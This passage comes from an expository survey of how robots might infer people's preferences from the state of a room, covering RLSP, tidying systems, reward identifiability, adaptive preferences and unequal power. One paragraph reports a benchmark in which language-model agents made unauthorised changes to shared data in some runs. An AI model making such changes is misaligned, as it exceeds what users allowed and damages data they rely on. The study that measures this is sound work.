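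Lindner and colleagues also ran both methods in the 2019 gridworlds, where the difference between them bears directly on side effects. Deep RLSP behaved as the original algorithm had. Feature averaging inferred that the robot shouldn't use up batteries, because a battery was present in the observed state, so the robot let the train stop. In the apple room, it also rewarded the robot for staying where it had started, and the robot avoided the furthest tree. It failed to protect the vase because the feature counted broken vases, and there were none, so its weight was zero. That failure was more trivial, since counting whole vases would probably have fixed it.

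Feature averaging is close to the penalty on changed features, since both treat the observed state as something to preserve. Preserving it is enough when the state already looks like what Alice wants. If she was partway through a job, or had used something up to get what she wanted, the robot has to consider what she did.

These gridworld runs are the only test of side effects in the 2021 work, and the researchers made them easier in two ways. They used the hand-made features, because a door in a gridworld is just a location and nothing would lead an autoencoder to single it out. They also chose λ, the relative weight of the inferred and specified rewards, knowing that the specified reward alone always led to bad behaviour. They raised the weight of the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. A designer who doesn't know whether the specified reward is faulty can't choose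 λ this way.

The MuJoCo tests measured how well an agent copied a skill, and there was nothing in the cheetah's path that it could break. Lindner and colleagues expected Deep RLSP to also help avoid side effects, but they didn't test this with learned features. They also found that the inferred rewards for balancing and jumping worked only under light optimization. When they trained new policies thoroughly on the balancing reward, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

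Deep RLSP still needed a simulator to simulate forwards in time. When the researchers replaced it with a learned model, the resulting policies worked inside the model but not in the actual environment. Lindner and Shah wrote in an AIhub article that the approach was unlikely to work as it stood in much bigger environments or on real robots. They also pointed out that the "human" and the "robot" in their experiments had the same body, so the robot could use the policy inferred for the human. A household robot with a different body from Alice's couldn't copy her movements so directly.

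### Learning from other people's homes

A robot putting away groceries has to decide which shelf a new jar belongs on, and the existing contents of the shelves are evidence. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) applied the technique that online shops use to recommend products. The researchers asked 1,284 people whether they would keep various pairs of groceries on the same shelf and collected 37,597 answers. Their model predicts person j's answer about pair i as

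r̂ᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ·tⱼ

Here μ is the average answer, bᵢ is how readily people in general put that pair together, and bⱼ is how readily this person puts things together. The model learns the lists of numbers sᵢ and tⱼ from the data, and they capture how this person's taste differs from the average. Given 12 of a new person's answers, the model predicted 65 per cent of the others exactly, on a scale of no, maybe and yes. Predicting the average answer for each pair for everyone was right 50 per cent of the time.

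In a demonstration, Abdo and colleagues used a camera to gather the evidence from the shelves. When somebody moved the coffee from the shelf with the tea to the shelf with the flour, the system changed its plan and put the cake mix and sugar on separate shelves. The link between coffee and cake mix came from the habits of the people in the survey, not from anything in the scene.

*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) predicts exact positions rather than shelves. Its system, NeatNet, compresses a person's arrangement of a scene into a short "preference vector" and is trained to rebuild the scene from that vector and the names of the objects. The vector is too short to store every position, so it has to encode broader habits. When the researchers limited it to two numbers, the vectors of left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

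Kapelyukh and Johns collected arrangements from 75 people in a simulator, trained NeatNet on 67 of them and had the other eight score arrangements from 0 to 10. On average, the eight gave 8.8 to NeatNet's versions of scenes they had arranged and 8.5 to their own arrangements. Kapelyukh and Johns attribute the difference to NeatNet using data from other users to smooth out small errors in how people had placed things.

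In another test, NeatNet had to place a missing item on a dining table. Its placements were off by 2.6 cm on average, compared with 10.4 cm when using the item's average position among the training users. The exception was the plate, for which the average position was slightly better, presumably because nearly everyone puts a plate in the same spot.

These systems don't model dynamics or simulate anyone's past. Data from other homes partly replaces this by showing which aspects of an arrangement vary from person to person and which tend to go together. The systems therefore don't need a simulator or an estimate of how long Alice was in the room, but they also don't account for the effort an arrangement took. A house of cards is an easy case for RLSP, since somebody must have built it. Hardly any other home has one on the table, so data from those homes gives little reason to leave it alone.

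Tidying systems also differ from RLSP in their output, which is a place for each object rather than weights that a robot can trade off against its task. A robot that predicts that a mug belongs by the kettle still has no measure of how bad it would be to leave the mug elsewhere or break it.

### Language models and partly arranged rooms

More recent systems use a language model as a source of general knowledge about homes. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) compares several of these systems on a benchmark called PARSEC. For the benchmark, 72 people each arranged six sets of objects in one of 15 simulated settings, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. Hiding some of the objects in the resulting 432 arrangements produced about 110,000 test cases. A system is given the partly arranged setting, and in some cases the person's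 earlier arrangements, and has to put the hidden objects back.

| System | Evidence about the person | Objects placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Earlier arrangements and current scene | 59% |
| APRICOT, without questions to the user | Earlier arrangements and current scene | 53% |
| TidyBot, random example | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current scene only | 37% |
| NeatNet | Earlier arrangements | 28% |

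ContextSortLM, the researchers' own system, has a language model turn the earlier arrangements into a list of acceptable places for each kind of object. ConSOR comes closest to RLSP's situation, because its only evidence about the person is the current scene. Its accuracy fell to 31 per cent in types of setting it hadn't trained on. The top three systems in the table all use GPT-4 and ConSOR doesn't, so the gap in accuracy reflects the difference in models as well as in evidence. NeatNet had little training data for each setting. The version of GPT-4 they used dates from June 2023, and a current model might do considerably better.

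Exact matches understate how acceptable the results are, since people often don't mind which of two shelves a jar is on. Ramachandruni and Chernova had 108 online raters compare the predictions. The raters judged that ContextSortLM perfectly matched the person's preferences in 38 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the type of setting. It did worst in crowded settings, and one misplaced object, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, could cause wrong predictions.

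*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) addresses this weakness. Its system uses a small model of the person's preferences, consults a language model when that model's predictions are uncertain, and can leave an object unplaced. The paper also reports that existing systems struggle when a partly arranged scene contains errors.

Other people's homes are a limited guide because people arrange things so differently. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 63 people arranged the same objects in a simulated kitchen and living room. The average overlap between two people's layouts was 0.27, where 1 means identical. With ten objects, that is about four in the same place. Kitchens were more alike (0.33) than living rooms (0.22).

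The researchers explained the choices with four considerations: what fits the space, what is convenient, what belongs together and what most people would expect. They built a planner that weighted these using each person's answers to a questionnaire, rather than inferring the weights from the room. For four selected participants, it put between 40 and 90 per cent of objects where the person had. In both living-room cases, it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl.

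Their findings also suggest why success at tidying is weak evidence that a robot will avoid harm. The study counted safety and hygiene as part of what most people would expect, and participants rarely gave that as a reason for being satisfied with a layout. Fashae and colleagues suggest that such norms rule out some placements before people choose among the rest by personal taste. Tests of personalisation mostly measure the preferences that differ between people, so a robot could do well on them by learning who keeps mugs by the kettle, even if it had never learned to keep bleach away from food.

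Some work with newer models looks for unstated preferences in behaviour instead of in the state. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives models videos or exact written logs of people's actions and tests whether the models' plans respect those people's unstated preferences. Plans made directly from the demonstrations matched the preferences poorly.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published large-scale test of whether inferring preferences from the state of the world prevents side effects, but there are large tests of side effects in software agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 language models on 201 tasks in which they could change shared data. The agent made a change that the user hadn't authorised in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. A program checks what the agent did against an explicit list of authorised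 changes for each task. A comparable test of state-based inference would have to score agents on limits that they could work out only from how people had left the data.

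## How much can one observed state settle about preferences?

Seeing one room can leave a robot unsure of Alice's preferences for two reasons. The room is a small sample of what she does, so the robot could learn more by seeing more rooms. But some preferences also lead to exactly the same behaviour, and the robot couldn't tell those apart however many rooms it saw. A preference is identifiable if enough data of this kind could distinguish it from every alternative.

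### How much information fits in one state

An upper limit follows from standard information theory. The two lines below are a derivation, not an experimental finding. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The mutual information I(θ; s₀) is the average amount by which seeing the state s₀ reduces uncertainty about Alice's weights θ. For a world with |S| possible states,

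I(θ; s₀) = H(s₀) − H(s₀ | θ) ≤ H(s₀)

H(s₀) ≤ log₂|S|

The first line holds because entropy can't be negative. The second holds because uncertainty about the state is greatest when all |S| states are equally likely.

If each of ten objects can be whole or broken, the world has 1,024 possible states, so observing one state gives the robot at most 10 bits of information on average about Alice's reward. Suppose that reward has 20 independent weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The robot would need 20 bits to learn the signs alone, and more to learn the sizes of the weights. Even in the best case, about a thousand combinations of signs would typically remain possible after the observation.

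Real evidence usually falls far below the limit. In the earlier vase calculation, one trip provides 0.47 bits about whether Alice cares when the vase is in her way, but 0.003 bits when it is in the far corner. The limit applies only to the average, so an improbable state such as a house of cards can provide more.

A real room has so many possible states that log₂|S| is very large. Most of that capacity is taken up by details, such as where the dust has settled, that depend very little on what anyone wants. In practice, then, the tighter limit comes from different preferences that produce the same behaviour.

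### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what a robot could learn from unlimited data. They treat a source of evidence as a function f that turns a reward function into data, and they group together all reward functions for which f gives the same data. This grouping is the "invariance partition" of f. With enough data the robot can identify the right group, but not which reward function in that group is the right one.

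Choosing within the group may not be necessary. Let g be the function that turns a reward into whatever the robot needs, such as the best route. The evidence is good enough for that purpose if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. The robot may then have the wrong reward and still take the right route.

Potential shaping is the best-known way to change a reward without changing behaviour. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and sets

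R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount rate γ is the factor by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 1 and Alice can cross the room in two steps, either over the vase or around it. Let Φ be 5 on the vase's square and 0 everywhere else.

| Route | R₁: first step, second step | Total | R₂: first step, second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the vase | −5, 0 | −5 | 0, −5 | −5 |
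| Round the vase | −1, 0 | −1 | −1, 0 | −1 |

Under R₁, Alice dislikes breaking the vase. Under R₂, she doesn't mind breaking it but dislikes walking away afterwards. Φ adds an amount when she enters a state and subtracts it when she leaves, so the totals are the same and Alice goes round the vase 98 per cent of the time in both cases. A robot that plans the whole trip will also go round it with either reward. Shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so this ambiguity is mostly harmless. It could still mislead a person who reads the weights, or a robot that plans only one step ahead, which under R₂ would step on the vase to avoid the immediate loss of 1.

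*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in a standard model of noisy choice, if the dynamics and discount rate are known and the reward depends only on states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous worlds, except that rewards in situations that never arise also remain undetermined. To narrow down the reward further, an algorithm has to restrict its form. RLSP does this by attaching weights to features of a state, so a weight on the number of broken vases can't represent a dislike of walking away from one.

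All these results assume that the robot sees Alice's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. A robot that sees only where she ends up can never distinguish more than that. Once the dynamics and the probabilities of her starting states are fixed, her policy determines the probability of every end state:

reward → policy → probabilities of end states → one observed state

If two rewards give the same policy, they also give the same probabilities of end states, so no number of observed rooms could distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's ambiguity about the reward. The end state usually adds more ambiguity, because different policies can produce the same room. If Alice's feet leave no mark on a carpet, for example, the room looks the same whether she always crosses it or always avoids it.

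### Which ambiguities change what the robot should do

Other differences between rewards are harmless in some settings and harmful in others. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, discusses changes of scale and constant shifts. Skalse and colleagues cover outcomes and unreachable situations.

| What Alice's behaviour leaves open | Harmless if | Matters if |
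|---|---|---|
| Scale: all rewards are twice as large and her choices twice as noisy | The robot follows only the inferred reward | The robot adds the inferred reward to a task reward |
| A constant added to the reward at every step | Every run has the same length | The robot can finish early |
| How reward divides between the possible outcomes of an action | The robot faces the same odds as Alice | The robot's odds are different |
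| Reward in situations she could never reach | The robot can't reach them either | The robot can reach the top shelf |

A constant offset in the inferred reward can lead the robot to break the vase. Suppose the true rewards favour the detour around the vase by 4 units, but the detour takes two extra steps. If the inferred reward is 3 lower at every step, the extra steps subtract 6 units, which outweighs the detour's advantage, so the robot walks through the vase.

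Scale matters particularly for RLSP because it adds the inferred reward to the specified one. Alice would behave the same way if all her reward weights were ten times smaller and she were ten times less noisy, so her behaviour alone can't show whether a broken vase has a weight of −5 or −0.5. If a detour reduces the robot's task reward by 1, the robot goes round the vase when the weight is −5 but straight through it when the weight is −0.5. RLSP sets the scale by assuming a fixed level of noise, so any error in that assumption leads to an error in the weights.

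The row on outcomes is a problem for robots whose abilities differ from Alice's. Suppose she drops the vase half the time she carries it, and her behaviour shows that carrying it is worth −5 to her on average. She may lose 10 when it breaks and nothing when it doesn't, or lose 5 either way because she dislikes carrying things. A robot that drops the vase once in a hundred attempts should expect −0.1 in the first case and −5 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the robot's dynamics differ from those in the training environment, the inferred reward can be almost anything. Their theorem assumes that the reward can depend on both the action and the state it leads to, so it doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the current state, as RLSP's do.

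### What a list of features can exclude

The reward that best explains a single state may be useless. Take the room with ten objects, and suppose Alice cares only about the vase, while the other nine objects are equally likely to end up whole or broken. Her true reward then gives the observed state a probability of 0.982 / 2⁹, or about 0.002. A rival reward is 1 in exactly the observed state and 0 everywhere else:

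R(s) = 1 if s = s₀, otherwise 0

If this reward is multiplied by a large number and Alice has enough time, she will reach s₀ almost every time. The observed room is therefore about 500 times more likely under this rival reward than under her true one. A robot that adopts the rival reward would treat a cup out of place, a broken vase and a house on fire as equally bad. Lindner and colleagues kept their reward a weighted sum of features to avoid this kind of solution.

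A short list of features excludes the rival because any two states with the same feature values must get the same reward. In the 2019 room, a robot standing by the window and a robot standing by the sofa may have identical features, so no set of weights can single out one of them. A longer list makes the rival harder to exclude. With one feature for each of the ten objects, the weights can reward every object for being as it is, which makes s₀ the only best state again. The prior and the simulation of the past then limit the weights, because the simulation gives little weight to anything Alice never had a chance to change.

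Lindner and colleagues point out that even the simulation has a degenerate solution, in which the room always looked as it does now and Alice did nothing. They didn't encounter this in their experiments, but they thought that knowing her starting state might be crucial for preventing it in some applications.

Features also have to vary separately. Suppose every vase in the house is full of water, so that breaking one always wets the carpet. If b counts broken vases and w counts wet patches, then b = w in every state the robot can consider, and

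θ₁b + θ₂w = (θ₁ + θ₂)b

The data can reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is −5, the weights may be −5 and 0, 0 and −5, or +3 and −8. A bell-curve prior centred at zero, like the one in RLSP, splits the sum evenly, because −2.5 and −2.5 are the smallest weights that produce it. The split makes no difference while all the vases are full, but it matters when the robot meets an empty one and going round it would reduce the task reward by 3. If Alice cares about vases and not about carpets, the robot should go round, but with a weight of only −2.5 on broken vases, it breaks the vase. The earlier test had a similar problem, because batteries were linked to a running train.

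Anything missing from the robot's model can have a similar effect, because the learned weights will shift to account for it. Alice may avoid one side of the room because she believes a floorboard is loose there. A robot whose model omits this belief will attribute her route to whatever feature is nearby. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* lists beliefs and constraints among the factors a learned reward can absorb in this way.

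### Separating what people value from how badly they choose

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how Alice turns her preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot knows Alice's policy π perfectly and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

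Any reward function will do, because some planner always turns it into the observed behaviour. If Alice walks round the vase, these pairs all fit:

- She wants the vase whole and plans fairly well.
- She wants nothing (R = 0), and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward is.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- She wants the vase broken, and her planner reliably picks the actions that are worst for her.

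Preferring the simplest explanation can't rule out the wrong accounts of what Alice wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program for "wants nothing" or "wants to do exactly this" needs only a description of Alice's behaviour and a few extra lines. The pair in which she wants the vase broken is the true pair with two minus signs added, so its program is almost the same length.

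They also argue that the realistic pair is longer than the degenerate ones, since it has to specify which of Alice's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Their example is anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

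This part of the argument is open to doubt. The realistic pair may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and real preferences and biases could still be the shortest way to generate it. Similar reasoning would count against physics, since a "law" that lists everything that has happened fits the evidence perfectly. The pair with two minus signs is harder to dismiss. Physicists can ignore a double negation because it changes no prediction, but a robot that adopts Alice's reward without her planner keeps only one of the two minus signs, so it breaks the vase.

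More observation doesn't help with this problem, because the robot already knows everything Alice would do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if a robot can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must use something besides simplicity to judge one another's preferences and mistakes, since they do this all the time and often agree. They call the shared assumptions that make this possible "normative assumptions", because these assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake and can't come from observation alone. RLSP has one built in: it assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, which rules out the possibility that she reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

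*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers how many such assumptions a machine would need. In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring as a bias, and the machine can then make sense of psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to be enough. Anchoring is formally close to a matter of taste, and a machine that can't yet tell a bias from a preference will treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behavior.

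Researchers can also build known biases into the model of the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts, including models of people who dislike risk or give too much weight to the present. In one empirical study it cites, a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved.

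Even a correct model of a person's bias may not be enough to settle her preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. In its example, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits +30. In advance, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a person who doesn't foresee that she will change her mind buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

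Very different values can produce the same behaviour in this model. Suppose Alice gets +1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. Buying is still better than not buying by 1, and exercising is still worse than going home by 1, so the probabilities of her mistakes are also the same. Even a robot that knows exactly how she discounts can't tell whether she wants to get fit and keeps putting it off, or likes being a member and dislikes exercise. Without discounting, the first Alice would gain 13 by following her plan, while the second would be better off going home. Skalse and Abate prove that almost every environment has pairs of rewards like these, which produce the same behaviour but have different best policies for somebody whose preferences are consistent over time.

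The robot in front of the vase needs to know much less than Alice's full reward function. If a broken vase has a weight of −5 when she wants it intact and 0 when she doesn't care, and the detour reduces the task reward by 1, the robot should take the detour whenever the probability that she wants the vase intact is above 0.2. It doesn't need to know whether the weight is −5 or −50. If it also allows that she may want the vase broken, with a weight of +5, the probability that she wants it intact has to exceed the probability that she wants it broken by more than 0.2. The two minus signs therefore matter even for this small decision, because a robot that found both explanations equally likely would walk through the vase.

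### What narrows the possibilities

Observing more states raises the information limit in proportion to their number if the observations are independent, so two states from the 1,024-state world could in principle determine the 20 signs. The observations have to record separate stretches of behaviour, so ten photographs of an undisturbed room provide no more information than one. If Alice's policy leaves two rewards indistinguishable, more states from the same environment won't separate them.

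An earlier state, such as a photograph from last week, shows the robot which parts of the room have changed. If Alice's preferences had no influence on that earlier state, the two states together can still reveal at most log₂|S| bits about them, but the robot can get closer to that limit because it no longer has to guess what was there before she acted. On average, seeing the earlier state can't reduce what the robot learns, but in a particular case it can weaken the inference, as it did for the far-away vase.

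Observing a second house, where the vases are empty, lets us separate the vase's weight from the carpet's. If the weights add up to −5 in the first house and the vase alone has a weight of −3 in the second, the carpet has a weight of −2. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of evidence about behaviour have similar ambiguities within one environment, and they suggest combining data from several. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward inferred from environments with sufficiently different dynamics will carry over to a new one, even if the reward isn't fully identified. Data from more houses still can't separate Alice's values from irrationality, since she could want the opposite of what she does in every house.

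Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell Alice when the inferred and specified rewards conflict, and ask her about it. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, but the robot can choose which bit. For example, if every vase in the house holds flowers, the robot can't learn from watching whether Alice would mind if it broke an empty one, but it can ask her.

Comparisons can also reveal how strong a preference is. If Alice repeatedly chooses between two short sequences of events and her mistakes follow the Boltzmann model, choosing one 73 per cent of the time means it is better by 1 unit of reward, and choosing it 98 per cent of the time means it is better by about 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind would identify the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. If she never made a mistake, the robot would learn only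 which sequences she prefers, not by how much.

Answers also have biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the same questions come in a different order. Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's essay, suggested using the gap between what people do and what they approve of to identify biases. If Alice snaps at a guest and later disapproves of it, the difference is a clue that her first reaction was a bias. Asking also takes her time, so the robot should ask only when the answer would change what it does. For example, it should wait to ask about empty vases until one is in the way.

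## When is the state of the world a poor record of what people want?

RLSP treats the room the robot finds as the result of Alice pursuing her preferences. If that assumption is wrong, more data won't correct it and may only make the robot more confident in a mistaken conclusion. Some features of the world suit people although nobody arranged them. Others don't suit people, but the robot may misread them because it misjudges what people could have done about them or overlooks that several people with different aims produced them.

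### Things people need but didn't make

People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, and it does, but Shah and colleagues point out that this is in spite of what people do. RLSP looks for preferences that explain human choices, so it wouldn't find this one.

Distant stars are a simpler case because nobody can affect them at all. Suppose Alice's reward includes a weight on a certain star continuing to shine. The star shines whichever action she takes, so the weight adds the same amount c to the value Q of every action and cancels out of her choice probabilities:

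exp(Q(a) + c) / Σ exp(Q(b) + c) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b))

where the sums run over all her possible actions b. Alice behaves the same way whatever the weight is, so RLSP's estimate stays at the centre of its prior, which is zero. This does no harm as long as the robot has no more power over the star than Alice does. Shah and colleagues consider the oxygen problem of limited relevance for household robots too, but think it may become important for more capable systems.

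People do affect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and the robot could wrongly infer that they want more of it. Suppose a fire is worth +3 to Alice for its warmth and −1 for its carbon dioxide, and every fire produces both. The robot can infer only the sum, +2, from her choices. As with the vases full of water, a prior centred at zero splits the sum evenly, so the robot gives warmth and carbon dioxide a weight of +1 each. If it later finds a way to heat the house without a fire, it will count the cleaner air as a loss.

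### Misjudging what people could have done

A robot that doesn't know dust settles on its own will infer that Alice made the vase dusty. Slow processes like this are easy to miss. For example, a model learned from a few hours of recordings would include the toy train's movement but hardly any dust settling.

Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2019 paper, has also suggested that surprising order is a sign that people care about it. But ice crystals and anthills are orderly too, so the robot still has to know what order arises without people. It could instead look for patterns that recur, such as vases that are nearly always whole. But Shah himself notes that most cliffs have no warning signs, so a robot that preserves patterns might stop people from putting signs up.

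Shah isn't very worried about the need for a model of the dynamics. How dust settles doesn't depend on anyone's values, so a powerful AI system should understand it anyway. He is less sure about the list of features. A good list might follow from understanding the world, or it might seem natural only because people already think in those terms.

A robot can also arrive in the middle of a plan. Alice is moving house tomorrow, and her room is full of boxes. RLSP counts her reward only up to the moment the robot starts work, so in its model she gains nothing from what happens next. Packing took effort, and the only explanation left is that she wants a room full of boxes. The robot might then try to keep the boxes in place when the movers come. Knowing how long Alice has been acting doesn't prevent this mistake, because the missing part of the plan is still in the future.

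Shah calls this a bad model of Alice. He would replace it with an infinite-horizon model, in which she expects to keep acting after the robot arrives, so packing makes sense as a step towards the new flat. He says the researchers followed Maximum Causal Entropy IRL, which makes the same assumption but usually learns from demonstrations, where the assumption is more reasonable. By his account, they noticed the problem when the work was nearly finished and didn't redo it because the existing version worked well enough.

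Lack of time causes a similar error. Lindner and colleagues describe Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, and concede that the room wouldn't show how clean he would like it to be. If the robot underestimates how hard it is for Bob to spare an evening for tidying, it will infer that he doesn't mind the mess. Lack of money has the same effect, since a leaking roof may only show that repairs are expensive. A mess also doesn't show which parts of it Bob would keep. In an example from AIhub, a business card with a piece of gum could be rubbish or have sentimental value.

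A rough calculation shows how much a better model would help. In each case, the person is Boltzmann-rational and the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses:

- **Dust.** Alice either likes the vase dusty (+5) or doesn't care. Putting dust on the vase or wiping it off costs her 1.
- **Boxes.** Alice either likes having boxes in her room (+10) or wants to live in the new flat (+10, starting tomorrow). Packing costs her 3.
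- **Mess.** Bob either doesn't mind the mess or values a clean room at +5. The robot thinks tidying costs him 1, but it really costs him 8.

| What the robot sees | Mistaken conclusion | Belief with the wrong model | Belief with the right model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dusty vase | Alice likes dust | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| A room full of boxes | Alice likes boxes | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| A messy room | Bob doesn't mind mess | 0.98 | 0.51 |

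With the right model, the robot loses most of its false confidence but still doesn't learn what the person wants. It can't tell whether Bob would like a clean room. With the boxes, a longer horizon helps only if somebody has included living in the new flat among the features. Shah's reply about dynamics also works less well for Bob than for dust. A robot can learn how dust settles by watching it, but it can't easily learn how much Bob values his evening without already knowing something about his preferences.

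### Revealed and adaptive preferences

Economists often treat choices as evidence of what people prefer, an approach called revealed preference. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that satisfying a preference inferred this way need not make the person better off. For example, Alice may keep an ugly vase because she promised her sister she would. A robot that infers she likes the vase will be right to leave it alone, but it will keep protecting the vase after her sister has released her from the promise.

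Bob still wants a clean room, even if he never acts on that wish. Other people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey defines these as preferences people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or at least possible.

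Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the fox away from the grapes doesn't make him worse off, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects never to get them, so it is hard to justify keeping him away by citing his preferences. According to Breakey, Elster objected that such preferences aren't autonomous.

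According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum had a different concern, self-abnegation, in which people who live with deprivation learn to deny themselves things. Their capability approach therefore considers what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. A person who has learned to expect little may be content with little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as an often given reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing.

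*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences that philosophers had dismissed as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing. The paper separates the worthy ones from the unworthy by how the person who holds the preference appraises it. Someone who gave up hope of a career in music would pass this test if she is glad of the life she has instead, but might not if she resents having had to give it up.

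Both of them have a house without a piano, so a robot looking at the house couldn't apply the test. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* draws on a project about young people who had rejected higher education, where the same difficulty could arise. One may not want to study, while another may have ruled it out because it never seemed possible. Asking them would only partly help because, as the critics argue, deprivation is likely to distort people's assessments of their own wellbeing. When preferences are adaptive, an algorithm could correctly infer what a person now wants and still pass on the effects of her deprivation.

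### Many people and unequal power

RLSP assumes that one person shaped the room. Lindner and colleagues note that in any realistic environment many people act at once and constrain one another, and they expect this will probably require new algorithms.

People who each choose sensibly can together produce a state that none of them wants. Imagine 100 households in a valley. Lighting a fire gives a household 2 units of utility from warmth, but the smoke takes 0.1 from every household, including that one. Each household gains 1.9 by lighting a fire, so under the Boltzmann model about 87 of them do. A household with a fire then gets 2 from the warmth and loses 8.7 to the smoke, so it would be better off if no one lit a fire.

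A robot that assumed one person had shaped the whole valley would infer that a fire is worth about +1.9. For the valley as a whole, each fire is worth 2 − 10 = −8. The robot gets the sign wrong because a household can't change the smoke from the other chimneys, so that smoke cancels out when the household compares its options, as the star did for Alice.

Unequal power can also reverse a sign. As a simplification, let the state of a building reflect the sum of its users' preferences, with each person's preference weighted by their influence. The owner has 90 per cent of the influence and values an entrance ramp at −1 because of the expense. A tenant who uses a wheelchair has 10 per cent and values it at +5. The building then reflects a value of

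0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4

With equal influence, the value would be +2. The robot finds steps and no ramp, and infers a mild preference against ramps. The entrance looks the same whether the owner turned the tenant down, bargained with her over something else or never thought about her.

The state can also preserve the results of past wrongs. If Alice stole her vase from a neighbour, RLSP may correctly infer that she went to some trouble to bring it home. But the reward function it produces scores only the present state, and a stolen vase has the same features as one she bought. If the robot has learned to value having the vase in the house, it will count returning the vase as a loss.

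### A preference for the status quo

Most of these errors favour leaving things as they are. RLSP tends to treat a feature of s₀ as something to preserve unless its model attributes that feature to nature or chance. Shah accepts a version of this point. He argues that without a good model of people's mistakes, a system can't do better than the people it learns from, so it should mostly leave the state alone. On the podcast AXRP (2020), he said that the existing techniques for learning from behaviour assumed people were optimal, which he called "clearly false". RLSP allows for random mistakes, but not for a mistake that everybody makes.

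The bias could also reinforce itself. If a robot keeps an entrance unchanged for ten years, the next robot finds an entrance that has lasted ten years longer. In the gridworld tests, a longer history made RLSP more confident about what to leave alone. RLSP could not attribute the extra ten years to the first robot unless its model included that robot.

A bias towards the status quo is useful when a robot only has to cross a room, but it gets in the way when the task is to change something. Shah and Krasheninnikov use the messy room as their example, because a reward inferred from it won't favour cleaning even if the specified reward does. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into θ_task, for whatever Alice was trying to do, and θ_frame, for what she wanted to keep unchanged on the way. The robot would then maximize

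θ_frame + λθ_spec

and ignore θ_task. To separate the two parts, an algorithm could model several people who have different tasks but share the same frame preferences, or one person whose tasks change over time.

This would probably deal with the moving boxes, since few rooms are full of them. It would help the tenant less, because if most buildings in a town lack ramps, the absence of ramps looks like something everyone has agreed to keep, and the algorithm would put it in θ_frame.

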